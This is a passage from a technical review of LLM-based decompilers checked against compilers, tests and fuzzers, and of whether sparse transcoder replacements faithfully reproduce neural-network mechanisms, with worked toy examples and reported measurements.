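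By this standard, Decaf succeeded on 70.9% of the O2 functions and 56.8% of the unoptimised ones with 32 samples, compared with 38.0% and 24.6% with one. Matching is stricter than correctness, and more of the O2 functions (83.9%) passed their tests. But a match doesn't quite prove correctness, because Shypula and colleagues ignore the bytes that the linker fills in later, such as the addresses of called functions. A version that calls the wrong function could still match.

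By the earlier likelihood argument, every sample from a perfect model that reads the machine code would match. Decaf's 38.0% is only a rough measure of how far a trained model is from that ideal, because Decaf reads Ghidra's output, which omits some details of the machine code.

The method also needs the right compiler and settings. When Shypula and colleagues recompiled the samples with Clang instead of GCC, they found no matches, and the reranker's score fell from 83.9% to 70.5%. On binaries that still contained function names, it did worse than choosing by the model's own probabilities. They cite research on identifying the compiler behind a binary, which would make this requirement less restrictive.

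*Echo* uses a learned model to work toward a match over repeated attempts, so that a near miss can guide the next attempt. Decaf's developers had also tried training a model to revise its own outputs but found no significant improvement.

### Repairing code after a failure

The simplest repair loop returns compiler errors to the model. DecGPT, the system in *Refining Decompiled C Code with Large Language Models* (2023), used this loop to refine IDA's output. According to *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, DecGPT raised the share of outputs that compile from 45% to 75%. The LLM4Decompile paper describes the 75% as re-executability, but DecGPT's stated aim was code that recompiles.

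DecLLM (2025) adds feedback from running the code. According to Kohli, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *CHISEL-ing Back Source Code with AI-enabled Iterative Recovery*, DecLLM corrects compiler errors, then looks for differences from the original with a fuzzer that starts from a supplied test suite. When Liu, Sun and colleagues ran DecLLM with DeepSeek-V4, a general-purpose model, the share of functions that passed rose from 72.0% to 83.5% on HumanEval and from 60.7% to 67.4% on MBPP. The readability index fell from 0.52 to 0.42 on HumanEval and from 0.56 to 0.42 on MBPP. Re-prompting with Faultless reduced readability by a similar amount.

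DecLLM also runs the decompiled code, but not the original, under a tool that stops the program on memory errors. Kohli and colleagues object that this can make the model repair errors that are also in the original. An analyst looking for a buffer overflow might receive code without it, as happened with some of the vulnerable functions in the fuzzing experiments.

Other systems also rely on supplied tests. PCodeTrans inserts the decompiled function into the running program, uses the program's official tests, and traces differences from the original step by step. Agent4Decompile uses several language-model agents to check syntax, compilation and execution, and Kohli and colleagues note that it assumes supplied test cases. *Recompilation Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, after repair, 91 of 104 programs from Coreutils, a set of standard Unix tools, recompiled and passed the paper's tests.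 It describes this as limited evidence, not a proof of equivalence.

The systems differ in what decides whether an output is right.

| System | When it uses feedback | What judges behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| DecGPT | Repair | Nothing; compiler only |
| SK2Decompile | Training | Nothing; compiler and placeholder names |
| AutoDecompiler | Training and repair | Supplied tests |
| DecLLM | Repair | Supplied tests and a fuzzer |
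| PCodeTrans | Repair | Supplied tests and the original binary |
| D-LiFT | Training and selection | Original binary, by symbolic execution |
| Decaf | Selection | Original binary, by comparing machine code |
| CHISEL | Repair | Original binary, by fuzzing |

An analyst with an unknown program has the binary but seldom any tests, so a system that needs supplied tests works mainly on benchmarks.

### CHISEL and tests the model never saw

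CHISEL uses Gemma 4, a general-purpose model with 31 billion parameters, without training it. The model rewrites Ghidra's output, and if the rewritten code compiles, a fuzzer runs it alongside the original machine code and compares return values, written memory, printed text, crashes and hangs. The model then receives up to ten of the inputs on which the two programs differ and tries again, for at most five rounds. Because the fuzzer runs the original program, malware would need a sandbox.

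Kohli and colleagues tested CHISEL on 120 of the longest functions in ExeBench, each 46 to 265 lines long. They scored the final version of each function on at least 200 test cases held out from both the model and the fuzzer. Held-out cases are a better check on a new proxy than tests that also supplied the feedback.

| Feedback | Compiled (%) | Passed unseen tests (%) | Accepted but wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
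| None | 90.0 | 73.0 | – |
| Compiler | 96.6 | 77.1 | 20.2 |
| Compiler and basic fuzzer | 96.6 | 79.3 | 17.6 |
| Full CHISEL | 96.1 | 79.8 | 9.4 |

The last column is the share of wrong functions among those that the feedback loop accepted. Correctness on unseen inputs improved by 6.8 points, but 4.1 of those came from the compiler alone. According to the abstract, CHISEL recovers 26% of first-generation execution errors, but that figure includes functions that at first didn't compile. Of the functions that compiled but behaved wrongly, CHISEL repaired 15%.

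The fuzzer was more useful for detecting errors than for helping the model correct them. Without it, one in five accepted functions was wrong, compared with about one in eleven for the full system. Based on the published rates, CHISEL accepted roughly three quarters of its functions, and 46% of those it rejected passed every unseen test. Some of these may contain errors that the tests missed, and others may differ from the original only on inputs that no real program would supply, as LLM4Decompile's version of `decode6` did on enormous grids.

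## Why a sparse replacement can match outputs by a different computation

A decompiled function is correct if it matches the original on every input, however it computes its results. A replacement model must also compute its results the way the original network does, because researchers use it to learn how that network works. Two sorting programs can return the same list through quite different steps, and a description of one would mislead anyone trying to understand the other.

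In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic's interpretability team, Olah (2025) traces the problem to the move from autoencoders to transcoders. Any set of interpretable features that reconstructs a layer's activations is a valid description of them, but a transcoder imitates a computation and can produce the right outputs through the wrong steps. Olah admits that he underappreciated this difference when several researchers introduced transcoders in 2024, in papers including *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*.

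### What the loss leaves open

Training averages a transcoder's loss over activations from a large body of text, so the reconstruction term compares outputs only on that text. *How far can observation take us* calls agreement on every input in some domain observational faithfulness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that a test of outputs can't distinguish two mechanisms that always produce the same outputs. Such a test would rate both as equally faithful, even if the readable parts of one corresponded to nothing in the original model.

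When several transcoders reconstruct about equally well, the sparsity term decides between them. For a transcoder $T$, let $R(T)$ be its average reconstruction loss and $S(T)$ its average sparsity penalty, so that the total loss is $R(T) + \lambda S(T)$. Let $F$ be a transcoder that copies the MLP's own mechanism exactly, so that $R(F) = 0$, and let $G$ be one that works differently. Then $G$ has the lower loss whenever

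$$R(G) < \lambda\,\big(S(F) - S(G)\big).$$

If $G$ uses fewer active features than $F$, it can score better despite some reconstruction error. The comparison does not depend on how the network actually computes its output.

More data doesn't remove the bias, because it only gives better estimates of $R$ and $S$. Even with complete inputs, unlimited data and perfect training, a transcoder would still end up at $G$, whereas a decompiler trained on text likelihood would write only correct code. Setting $\lambda$ to zero would remove the bias, but also the pressure towards sparse, readable features.

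A per-layer transcoder's computation can't differ very much from the original model's, though, because it receives the true input to one MLP layer and has to predict that layer's output in a single step. Olah compares this to forcing two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably make them the same program. He then constructs a case where this constraint fails to prevent a different computation.

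### A feature that memorises one input

Olah's toy model computes the absolute value of every number in a list, using two neurons per number, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each number in an input is usually 0 and occasionally a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this network finds almost exactly these two features for each number.

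Olah then replaced a fraction of the training inputs with one fixed list, $p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots]$. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder developed a feature that fires on $p$ and writes $p$ as its output. He calls this a datapoint feature. The original network has no such feature and processes $p$ like any other list.

Here is a hand-built version of such a feature:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(10\,p \cdot x - 29), \qquad \text{contribution to the output} = z\,p.$$

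On $p$ itself, $p \cdot x = 3$, so $z = 1$ and the output is exactly right. On other inputs the feature almost never fires, because the first three numbers would have to add up to more than 2.9. The costs on $p$ follow from the set-up:

| Cost on the repeated input | Three absolute-value features | One datapoint feature |
|---|---|---|
| Active features | 3 | 1 |
| Activation times decoder length, summed | 3 | 1.73 |
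| The tanh penalty, with $c = 2$ | 2.89 | 1.00 |
| Reconstruction loss | 0 | 0 |

The datapoint feature saves nothing unless the three ordinary features stay off when $p$ appears. In Olah's trained transcoder, the ordinary features had rotated so that they were off on $p$. For example, the feature for the first number could become $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.6x_2 - 0.6x_3)$, which is 0 on $p$ and still correct when $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 0. If the other two features changed in the same way, the transcoder would return 0.4 and 0.4 instead of 1 and 1 on the list $[1, 1, 0, \dots]$. But if each number is independently nonzero 1% of the time, two or more of the first three are nonzero in only about 3 of every 10,000 ordinary inputs.

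So the transcoder makes a rare error in exchange for two fewer active features on 5% of its inputs. This reduces the sparsity penalty by about $2\lambda r$, where $r$ is the fraction of inputs equal to $p$. That fits Olah's finding, from varying $\lambda$ and $r$, that their product determines whether datapoint features form.

A datapoint feature isn't always a mistake. Language models very likely memorise some text, and a faithful transcoder should have features for that text. The transcoder alone won't show whether the original network memorised the input or only the transcoder did.

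### Comparing derivatives

Small changes to the input can show which of them did. If the first number in $p$ rises from 1 to 1.01, the original network's first output rises to 1.01 and the others stay at 1. The transcoder with the hand-built feature returns 1.1 for all three. The Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each input, records the difference. For the first three numbers, at $p$,

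$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 10 & 10 \\ 10 & 10 & 10 \\ 10 & 10 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two tables to the training loss. Computing full Jacobians for a large network would be far too expensive, so he multiplies both by a random vector $v$ and compares the results:

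$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\, \lVert J_{\text{MLP}}v - J_{\text{transcoder}}v \rVert_2^2,$$

if the entries of $v$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. In the toy model the extra term removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the first three numbers stayed slightly rotated.

A transcoder can reduce this term without becoming more faithful by adding features with large weights and very negative offsets. These features have steep slopes but are barely active, so they add little to the sparsity penalty. Olah found that the tanh penalty helps, because it is closer to a count of active features. He also doubts that matching the Jacobian exactly is desirable. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other things, its Jacobian will have one large component for that feature and nine small ones that are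 only interference.

Matching derivatives also conflicts with sparsity in a more basic way. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, note that the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian, roughly the number of independent directions in which its output can respond, is at most the number of active features. At $p$ the original's Jacobian has rank 3, so a transcoder with only one or two active features there can't match it, whatever its weights. Lindsey and colleagues also found that the match worsened as they made transcoders larger.

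### Skipping a step between layers

A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom because its features can also write to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that they learn to use this freedom to bypass intermediate steps. The researchers describe the experiments in a LessWrong post of the same title.

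They built a small network by hand, so its mechanism was known exactly. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$:

```
layer 0:   e = ReLU(a - b - 1)    f = ReLU(b - a - 1)
           g = ReLU(c - d - 1)    h = ReLU(d - c - 1)
layer 1:   i = ReLU(e + f + g + h - 1)
```

For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), `e` and `g` are 1, so `i` is 1. If `c` equals `d`, `g` and `h` are both 0, and so is `i`.

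The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly but never activated a feature in layer 1. Eight features in layer 0 produced the whole reconstruction. Four each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer together. The other four detected pairs that did not differ and cancelled the corresponding values. Anyone reading this transcoder would conclude that the inputs determine `i` directly. But the real network no longer produces the correct answer when the connection from layer 0 to layer 1 is cut.

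A per-layer transcoder trained on the same data did learn the second step. Its layer-0 features can't write to layer 1, so its layer-1 features have to produce `i`, and they read only `e`, `f`, `g` and `h`.

A transcoder that copied the network's five neurons would have 1.25 active features per input on average, one in layer 0 and 0.25 in layer 1. A complete lookup table would have one feature for each of the 12 inputs that produce any nonzero value, such as $\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$ for (1, −1, 1, −1). At most one of these features could fire at a time, so the average would be 0.75, and the penalty therefore favours the lookup table.

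The trained transcoder averaged about two features, more than either, but the researchers rescaled the activations first, which may have made the extra features necessary. So the experiment shows that training can settle on a shortcut, but not that it found the sparsest solution.

The example is also tiny, and the researchers acknowledge that lookup tables may not be feasible on larger problems. With ten pairs instead of two, the network would need 21 neurons and the table more than a million features. But a transcoder could memorise only the frequent inputs and handle the rest another way, as in Olah's toy model.

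### Why writing to later layers is cheap

In a language model with many layers, the incentive comes from how the penalty counts a feature's outputs. Ameisen and colleagues base it on the length of all the feature's output vectors joined together. If a feature writes equally strongly to $N$ layers, this length grows with $\sqrt{N}$. One feature writing to nine layers therefore has three times the length of a feature writing to one, while nine separate features writing to one layer each have nine times the length in total. The tanh further reduces the penalty for extra outputs, since it caps each feature's penalty at 1 however many layers the feature writes to.

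Other ways of enforcing sparsity don't remove the advantage. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) fixes the number of active features per token and lets training divide them among the layers. An early feature counts as one active feature whether it writes to one layer or to all of them.

Cross-layer transcoders are designed to let one feature write to several layers. When several layers strengthen the same feature in turn, one cross-layer feature can represent the whole chain, which makes the graph easier to read. On a prompt asking for Copenhagen's country, Ameisen and colleagues' per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into layer 1. They warn that this gives the replacement a different causal structure from the original. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature and the two then reinforce each other, which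 the cross-layer graph doesn't show.

The LessWrong post suggests a way to distinguish repetition from a real intermediate step. If an early layer writes in a direction unrelated to the one a later layer writes in, the later layer is probably transforming the information. Blocking the connection between the two layers is a stronger test, because it should break a two-step computation but leave a repeated feature intact.

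One reader of the post objected that an unfaithful replacement matters only if it makes wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1. The lookup table would fail that test. On the input (1, −1, 0.6, −0.6), the network's `e` is 1 and the table's is 0.2, although `i` is 0.2 in both. The researchers replied that even agreement on new inputs wouldn't show that a replacement is faithful, because one network could multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school, and both would always get the right answer.

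### Other constraints on the replacement

For cross-layer transcoders, the researchers favour adding up the lengths of a feature's output vectors separately, so that writing to $N$ layers counts as $N$ instead of $\sqrt{N}$ in the sparsity penalty. They had not tested this. A reader who tried it on the language model Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers. That would be expected if the sum went inside the penalty's tanh, which still can't exceed 1. For the change to work, each layer's output would probably need its own tanh.

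They also suggest letting each feature write only to the next few layers. With 80 layers and a limit of five, this cuts the number of layer-to-layer connections from about 3,200 to 400 or fewer, so training would also take less compute. Features could still skip steps within those layers, and a feature that really persists through the whole network would need several copies. Another idea is to reward features whose activity follows that of real neurons in the same layer.

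*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) trained per-layer transcoders with each feature starting at the input direction of a real neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, this raised the share of trained features whose input direction resembled some neuron's from 11% to 92%, with no loss in reconstruction. The increase doesn't show that these features are useful. Under one common training method, many features barely move from their random starting points, so some of the additional neuron-like features may resemble neurons only because they started there.

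Lindsey and colleagues change the units themselves. A transcoder feature adds a fixed vector to the output, scaled by its activation. In their sparse mixture of linear transforms, each active unit applies a matrix to the layer's input:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x.$$

Here $e_t$ and $b_t$ determine when unit $t$ is active, $\phi$ is a nonlinear function, and the product $U_t V_t$ is a matrix of rank up to 512. A few active units can therefore have a high-rank Jacobian, so high rank no longer conflicts with sparsity. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) describes a similar design with full-rank matrices that share parameters.

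Arithmetic shows why units that apply a matrix might be closer to the network's own method. Transcoders represented addition with features for individual cases, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically so that simple transformations can add them, and a lookup table of individual cases doesn't capture this. However, a matrix is harder to interpret than a vector. Lindsey and colleagues could usually tell when a unit was active but had more trouble working out what it did.

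### What sparsity makes possible, and which errors show up

Removing the sparsity penalty isn't a realistic remedy, because it would leave little that we could interpret. Even the sparse transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues, with roughly a hundred features active per token, produce graphs that need heavy pruning before a person can follow them.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) give more direct evidence in *Sparse Transformer* that sparsity produces readable units. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each sampled neuron and used it to predict which texts would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary language model with the same prediction error. Guessing would give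 50%.

The true units of this model are known, so researchers can also use it to test a transcoder. Korznikov and colleagues trained one with the same number of features as the layer and the same limit of eight active ones, so an exact copy was possible. The transcoder's reconstruction error was only 1%, but the cosine similarity between each neuron's true output vector and the closest learned one averaged 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees. A sparse autoencoder reached 0.465, and random vectors would score about 0.24. When the transcoder was allowed only four active features, half the true number, its score fell to 0.661. Imitating the layer's computation recovers the mechanism much better than rebuilding its activations does, but a transcoder can still reconstruct the output almost perfectly with units that differ noticeably from the true ones.

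Error terms are a partial safeguard because the graph shows them as separate nodes. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware in scrambled spelling, where nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so a reader can see that the graph doesn't explain how the model understood the request. But error terms show only failures of reconstruction. The hand-built datapoint feature reproduces $p$ exactly, and the shortcut transcoder reproduces both layers on all 16 inputs, so both have zero error.

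Interventions on the original network can reveal errors that reconstruction misses. Šekrst and Geld describe an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a Texas feature on the path to "Austin", and when the researchers replaced it with a California feature, the model answered "Sacramento". The researchers took the features from the transcoder but tested them in the original model, so a badly wrong graph would tend to predict effects that don't occur.

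The same check would expose the datapoint feature. In the transcoder, the first output depends on the second number in $p$, but changing that number in the original network does not affect the first output.

The cross-layer shortcut is harder to detect. The lookup-table feature for (1, −1, 1, −1) writes `e`, `g` and `i`, so the replacement predicts that suppressing this feature will remove the final answer. If a researcher subtracts `e` and `g` from the original network after layer 0, the neuron in layer 1 stops firing and the answer disappears, so the experiment appears to confirm the wrong graph. To expose the error, the researcher has to leave `e` and `g` in place and hide them only from layer 1. The replacement then predicts that `i` stays at 1, but in the original it drops to 0.

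## Measurements of replacement models inserted into neural networks

Toy examples show that a sparse replacement can produce the right output through the wrong mechanism, but not how often this happens in networks that people use. To find out, researchers insert the sparse model into a trained network and compare the result with the original. They usually compare outputs, which is much easier than comparing mechanisms.

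For language models there are two common measures. Top-token agreement is the share of positions where the original and the replacement have the same most likely next token. Some papers give the top-1 error instead, the share where they differ. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which appeared earlier in the analysis of likelihood training, compares all the probabilities. If the original gives the next token $v$ a probability of $y(v)$ and the replacement gives it $\hat y(v)$, then

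$$\mathrm{KL}(y \,\|\, \hat y) = \sum_v y(v) \log \frac{y(v)}{\hat y(v)}.$$

Papers usually report reconstruction error as a fraction of the activations' size. An error of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an error of 1 means it is no better than always predicting zero (or, in some papers, the average activation).

### From 50% agreement to 100%

The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained on their 18-layer test model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active on each token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 11.5%. With every MLP layer replaced, the model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than ordinary text because the researchers kept only those where the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. Agreement would probably be higher on unfiltered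 text, where many tokens are easy to predict.

Errors build up from layer to layer, so an 11.5% error can change half the predictions even if each layer alone changes few of them. If each of the 17 replaced layers preserved the top token 96% of the time, independently of the others, all 17 together would preserve it only about half the time, since $0.96^{17} \approx 0.50$.

By construction, a replacement model with error terms agrees fully with the original network on a single prompt, so a better guide to what the features explain is the share of influence on the output that runs through them. In one example graph, the researchers could trace 61% of the influence back through features to the input tokens, and the rest began at error terms. With per-layer transcoders, the figure was 37%.

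In the perturbation test of mechanistic faithfulness, the effects on the local replacement model and on the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4 one layer after the disturbance. If the real effect has length 1 and the predicted one has length $r$ and cosine $c$ with it, the squared error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc.$$

With $c = 0.8$ and an error of 0.4, $r$ is either 0.6 or 1. So the local model's prediction was typically about 37 degrees off in direction and between 60% and 100% of the right size. This conversion is rough because 0.8 and 0.4 are both averages.

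The predictions become much worse over later layers. Their direction becomes less accurate gradually, but their size can be very wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation steps are the cause.

Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction error and matched the original model's next token more often, but they were slightly worse at predicting the direction of a perturbation's effects and clearly worse at predicting their size. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar when they compared derivatives. Choosing a transcoder by reconstruction error, or even by next-token agreement, could therefore favor one that does worse on the perturbation test.

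The graphs still predict a good deal about the original network. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off one feature and measured the change in another, the size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph assigned to the pair. That figure is for pairs of features in general. Their case studies were an easier test because the researchers usually disturbed several related features at once and tried several layers, then used the layer with the largest effect.

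### Training on the rest of the network

The reconstruction loss weights errors equally in all directions, but an error's effect on the later layers depends on its direction. Suppose a layer outputs (10, 0.1), and everything after it depends only on the second number. A sparse model that predicts (10, 0) has a normalised error of 0.01/100.01, or about 0.0001, but loses the only information the later layers use. One that predicts (9, 0.1) has an error about 100 times as large but doesn't change the network's output.

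In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders to preserve a network's output. They inserted the autoencoder into the network, ran the remaining layers, and used the KL divergence between the original and modified outputs as the loss. These end-to-end autoencoders preserved more of the network's performance than ordinary ones while using fewer active features, and they were about as easy to interpret.

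An autoencoder trained with an output loss can make the later layers reach the right output through unusual activations. Braun and colleagues therefore also trained a version with an extra loss term that keeps the later layers' activations close to those in the original model.

End-to-end training takes a lot of compute because every step runs the whole network. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-to-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, got most of the benefit with much less compute by training autoencoders on reconstruction as usual and adding the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens. This removed 20% to 50% of the extra prediction error that the autoencoder caused. If such a short correction works, a sizeable part of the error caused by ordinary autoencoders is easy to fix, and poor output agreement does not by itself prove that the features are wrong.

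### What happens without the bridging loss

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, extended end-to-end training to every layer of a network at once. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model, with a version that DeepSeek had trained further to write out long chains of reasoning, the target model. Instead of imitating a whole MLP layer, each of their transcoders learns only what the further training changed:

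$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{target}}(x).$$

The replacement model has the target's attention layers, the base model's MLP layers, and a transcoder adapter beside each MLP. The adapters have 8,192 features in each of the 28 layers.

The training loss has five parts. One is the KL divergence between the outputs of the target and the replacement. Another is the normalised reconstruction error, summed over layers,

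$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NMSE}} = \sum_{\ell} \frac{\lVert \hat h_\ell - h_\ell \rVert_2^2}{\lVert h_\ell \rVert_2^2},$$

where $h_\ell$ and $\hat h_\ell$ are the hidden states (the running totals in the residual stream) of the target and the replacement after layer $\ell$. A third is the usual sparsity penalty. The remaining two parts make up the bridging loss. Write $M^\ell$ for layer $\ell$ of the target, $\hat M^\ell$ for the corresponding layer of the replacement, $y$ for the target's output, and $\circ$ for running one layer after another. Then

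$$\mathcal{L}^{r \to t} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathrm{KL}\big(y \,\|\, (M^L \circ \cdots \circ M^{\ell+1})(\hat h_\ell)\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}^{t \to r} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathrm{KL}\big(y \,\|\, (\hat M^L \circ \cdots \circ \hat M^{\ell+1})(h_\ell)\big).$$

In $\mathcal{L}^{r \to t}$, the replacement runs up to layer $\ell$ and passes its hidden state to the target, which finishes the computation. In $\mathcal{L}^{t \to r}$, the target runs up to layer $\ell$ and the replacement finishes. Both losses are small only if each model can continue from the other's hidden state. Computing them at every layer would be too slow, so each training step uses one randomly chosen $\ell$.

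Hu and colleagues then trained an adapter without the bridging loss, leaving the rest unchanged. Its reconstruction error stayed very low, meaning its hidden states were nearly the same as the target's. But when they swapped adapter layers into only part of the target model, the KL divergence rose substantially, most of all when the adapter layers replaced the final layers. The paper shows this increase in a chart and gives no numbers.

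One reason could be small errors in directions that later layers depend on, as in the (10, 0.1) example. Another possible reason is that the adapter layers learn to adapt to each other. For example, if an early adapter layer always writes a value that is 0.1 too low, a later one can learn to add 0.1 back. The two layers together give the right answer, but if the later layer follows the real network instead, its correction makes the value 0.1 too high. This would fit the larger effect for the final layers, because they receive the target's own hidden states, which they rarely received in training without the bridging loss.

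With the bridging loss, replacing some layers always did less damage than replacing all of them. This is good evidence that each adapter layer computes roughly the same thing as the layer it replaces. But it comes from one pair of models and a fairly easy task. The base model's own MLPs still do most of the computation, so the adapters need 0.1 to 10 active features per layer on each token, compared with 20 to 200 for typical transcoders.

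The table shows how often each model's top prediction differed from the target's, over 5 million tokens of the target's own text. The last column gives the share of benchmark answers that broke down into repetition, averaged over four sets of mathematics and science questions.

| Model | Top-1 error (%) | Answers that broke down (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2 | – |
| Target's attention with base MLPs | 28.5 | 31.6 |
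| Adapters, 0.1 active features | 13.6 | 12.0 |
| Adapters, about 10 active features | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| Base MLPs trained to imitate the target | 8.5 | 1.2 |
| Target model | 0 | 0.2 |

The base model agrees with the target on 61% of tokens even without an adapter, because much of any text is easy to predict. The model that combines the target's attention with the base model's MLPs agrees on more than 70%, but it hardly reasons and scores only 5% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Top-token agreement on unfiltered text therefore has to be very high to be informative.

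Small disagreements also matter more in long answers. The target writes about 13,000 tokens per AIME question. With the two sparsest adapters, about 27% of AIME answers broke down into repetition, while none of the target's did. Adapters still typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gained from the further training.

The second-to-last row of the table shows a problem with using output agreement to measure mechanism. Hu and colleagues made this model by training the base model's MLP layers to imitate the target's output, without sparsity. It matches the target better than any of the adapters, but it is a dense network that does not explain how the target works. There is also no reason to think that its MLP layers compute their results as the target's do, since they were trained only to produce the same output.

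### Replacing MLP layers in image models

Image models show the same mixture of good reconstruction and uneven behaviour. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues studied CLIP in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026). CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a text description of each class. Its image network is a transformer whose tokens are patches of the picture, plus one class token that collects information for the final answer. They trained cross-layer transcoders for the network's 12 MLP layers, using two versions of the network, three image datasets and three ways of enforcing sparsity.

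The transcoders typically explained 89% to 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs ($R^2$). The table shows pairs with nearly the same $R^2$ and how classification accuracy changed when the transcoders replaced every MLP layer on every token.

| Pictures and network | Sparsity method | $R^2$ | Original accuracy (%) | After replacement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 | JumpReLU | 0.937 | 66.0 | 62.5 |
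| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 | ReLU top-k | 0.937 | 66.0 | 58.8 |
| COCO, ViT-B/32 | Absolute top-k | 0.893 | 43.1 | 40.1 |
| COCO, ViT-B/16 | Absolute top-k | 0.895 | 43.6 | 34.2 |

These pairs are exceptions. Across all 18 combinations, the correlation between $R^2$ and lost accuracy is about −0.8, so better reconstruction usually means less damage. The largest loss, from 80.4% to 60.3% accuracy on ImageNet-100 images, came from a transcoder with an $R^2$ of 0.85, one of the lowest.

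Replacing only the class token's MLP outputs with transcoder outputs caused almost no loss in performance, even when done in all 12 layers. Chatzoudis and colleagues count this among the settings where transcoders are reliable substitutes. It is an easy test, though, because the patches keep their original MLPs and the class token can still collect correct information from them through attention. The coarser network has 49 such patches for each class token.

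Replacing layers raised accuracy in some settings. In one network, replacing the last five layers on the patch tokens raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 66.0% to 67.2%. The researchers mention such improvements as a strength, but a replacement that classifies more images correctly must disagree with the original on some of them. Accuracy measures how well the replacement does the task, whereas a faithful copy would also repeat the original's mistakes.

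The cross-layer transcoders did 0.4 to 2.8 percentage points worse than per-layer ones when the researchers replaced every layer on every token. In the language model of Ameisen and colleagues, the cross-layer version did better. Whether writing to later layers helps may depend on the network.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, inserted transcoders into FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images from text. The model starts with random noise and removes it in four steps, running a 57-block transformer at each step. The first 19 blocks have separate MLPs for text and image. The researchers trained transcoders for both MLPs in 16 of these blocks, for a total of 32 transcoders, and left the other 41 blocks unchanged.

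The normalised reconstruction errors ranged from 0.001 to 0.011 for the text MLPs and from 0.04 to 0.30 for the picture MLPs. With all 32 MLPs replaced and no error terms, the final latent (the compressed picture that a decoder turns into pixels) had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the original model's over 512 prompts. The pictures kept their composition, objects and style, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed. The 0.78 is hard to judge without knowing how similar the latents of two unrelated prompts would be if both started from the same noise.

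With error terms, the replacement model should match the original exactly. Mazur and colleagues checked this by inserting the corrected model at a single step and running the other steps normally. The similarity was 0.985 when they inserted it at the first step and 1.000 at the last. The only differences are rounding errors, which later steps amplify, so some of the drop to 0.78 may reflect the network's sensitivity to small errors more than the quality of the transcoders.

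### A match of 98.7%

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the highest figures for agreement between a replacement model and the original. For Qwen-3 0.6B, the smallest model studied, the two models' top tokens matched 98.7% of the time. The paper studies assistants that store facts between conversations, using three separate calls to a language model. Write extracts facts from a conversation, Manage decides whether to add, update or delete a stored fact, and Read answers a question from the stored facts.

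The 98.7% agreement is impressive only if it was measured without error terms, because including them guarantees near-perfect agreement. Without them, it would be far better than the 50% that Ameisen and colleagues found, even allowing for their harder prompts.

Mao and colleagues also tested whether the features they had traced affected the model's answer. They switched off the ten main features of each circuit and measured how much the probability of the model's own answer changed. They repeated this with ten random features active in the same layers. The causal gap is the difference between the two changes.

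| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |

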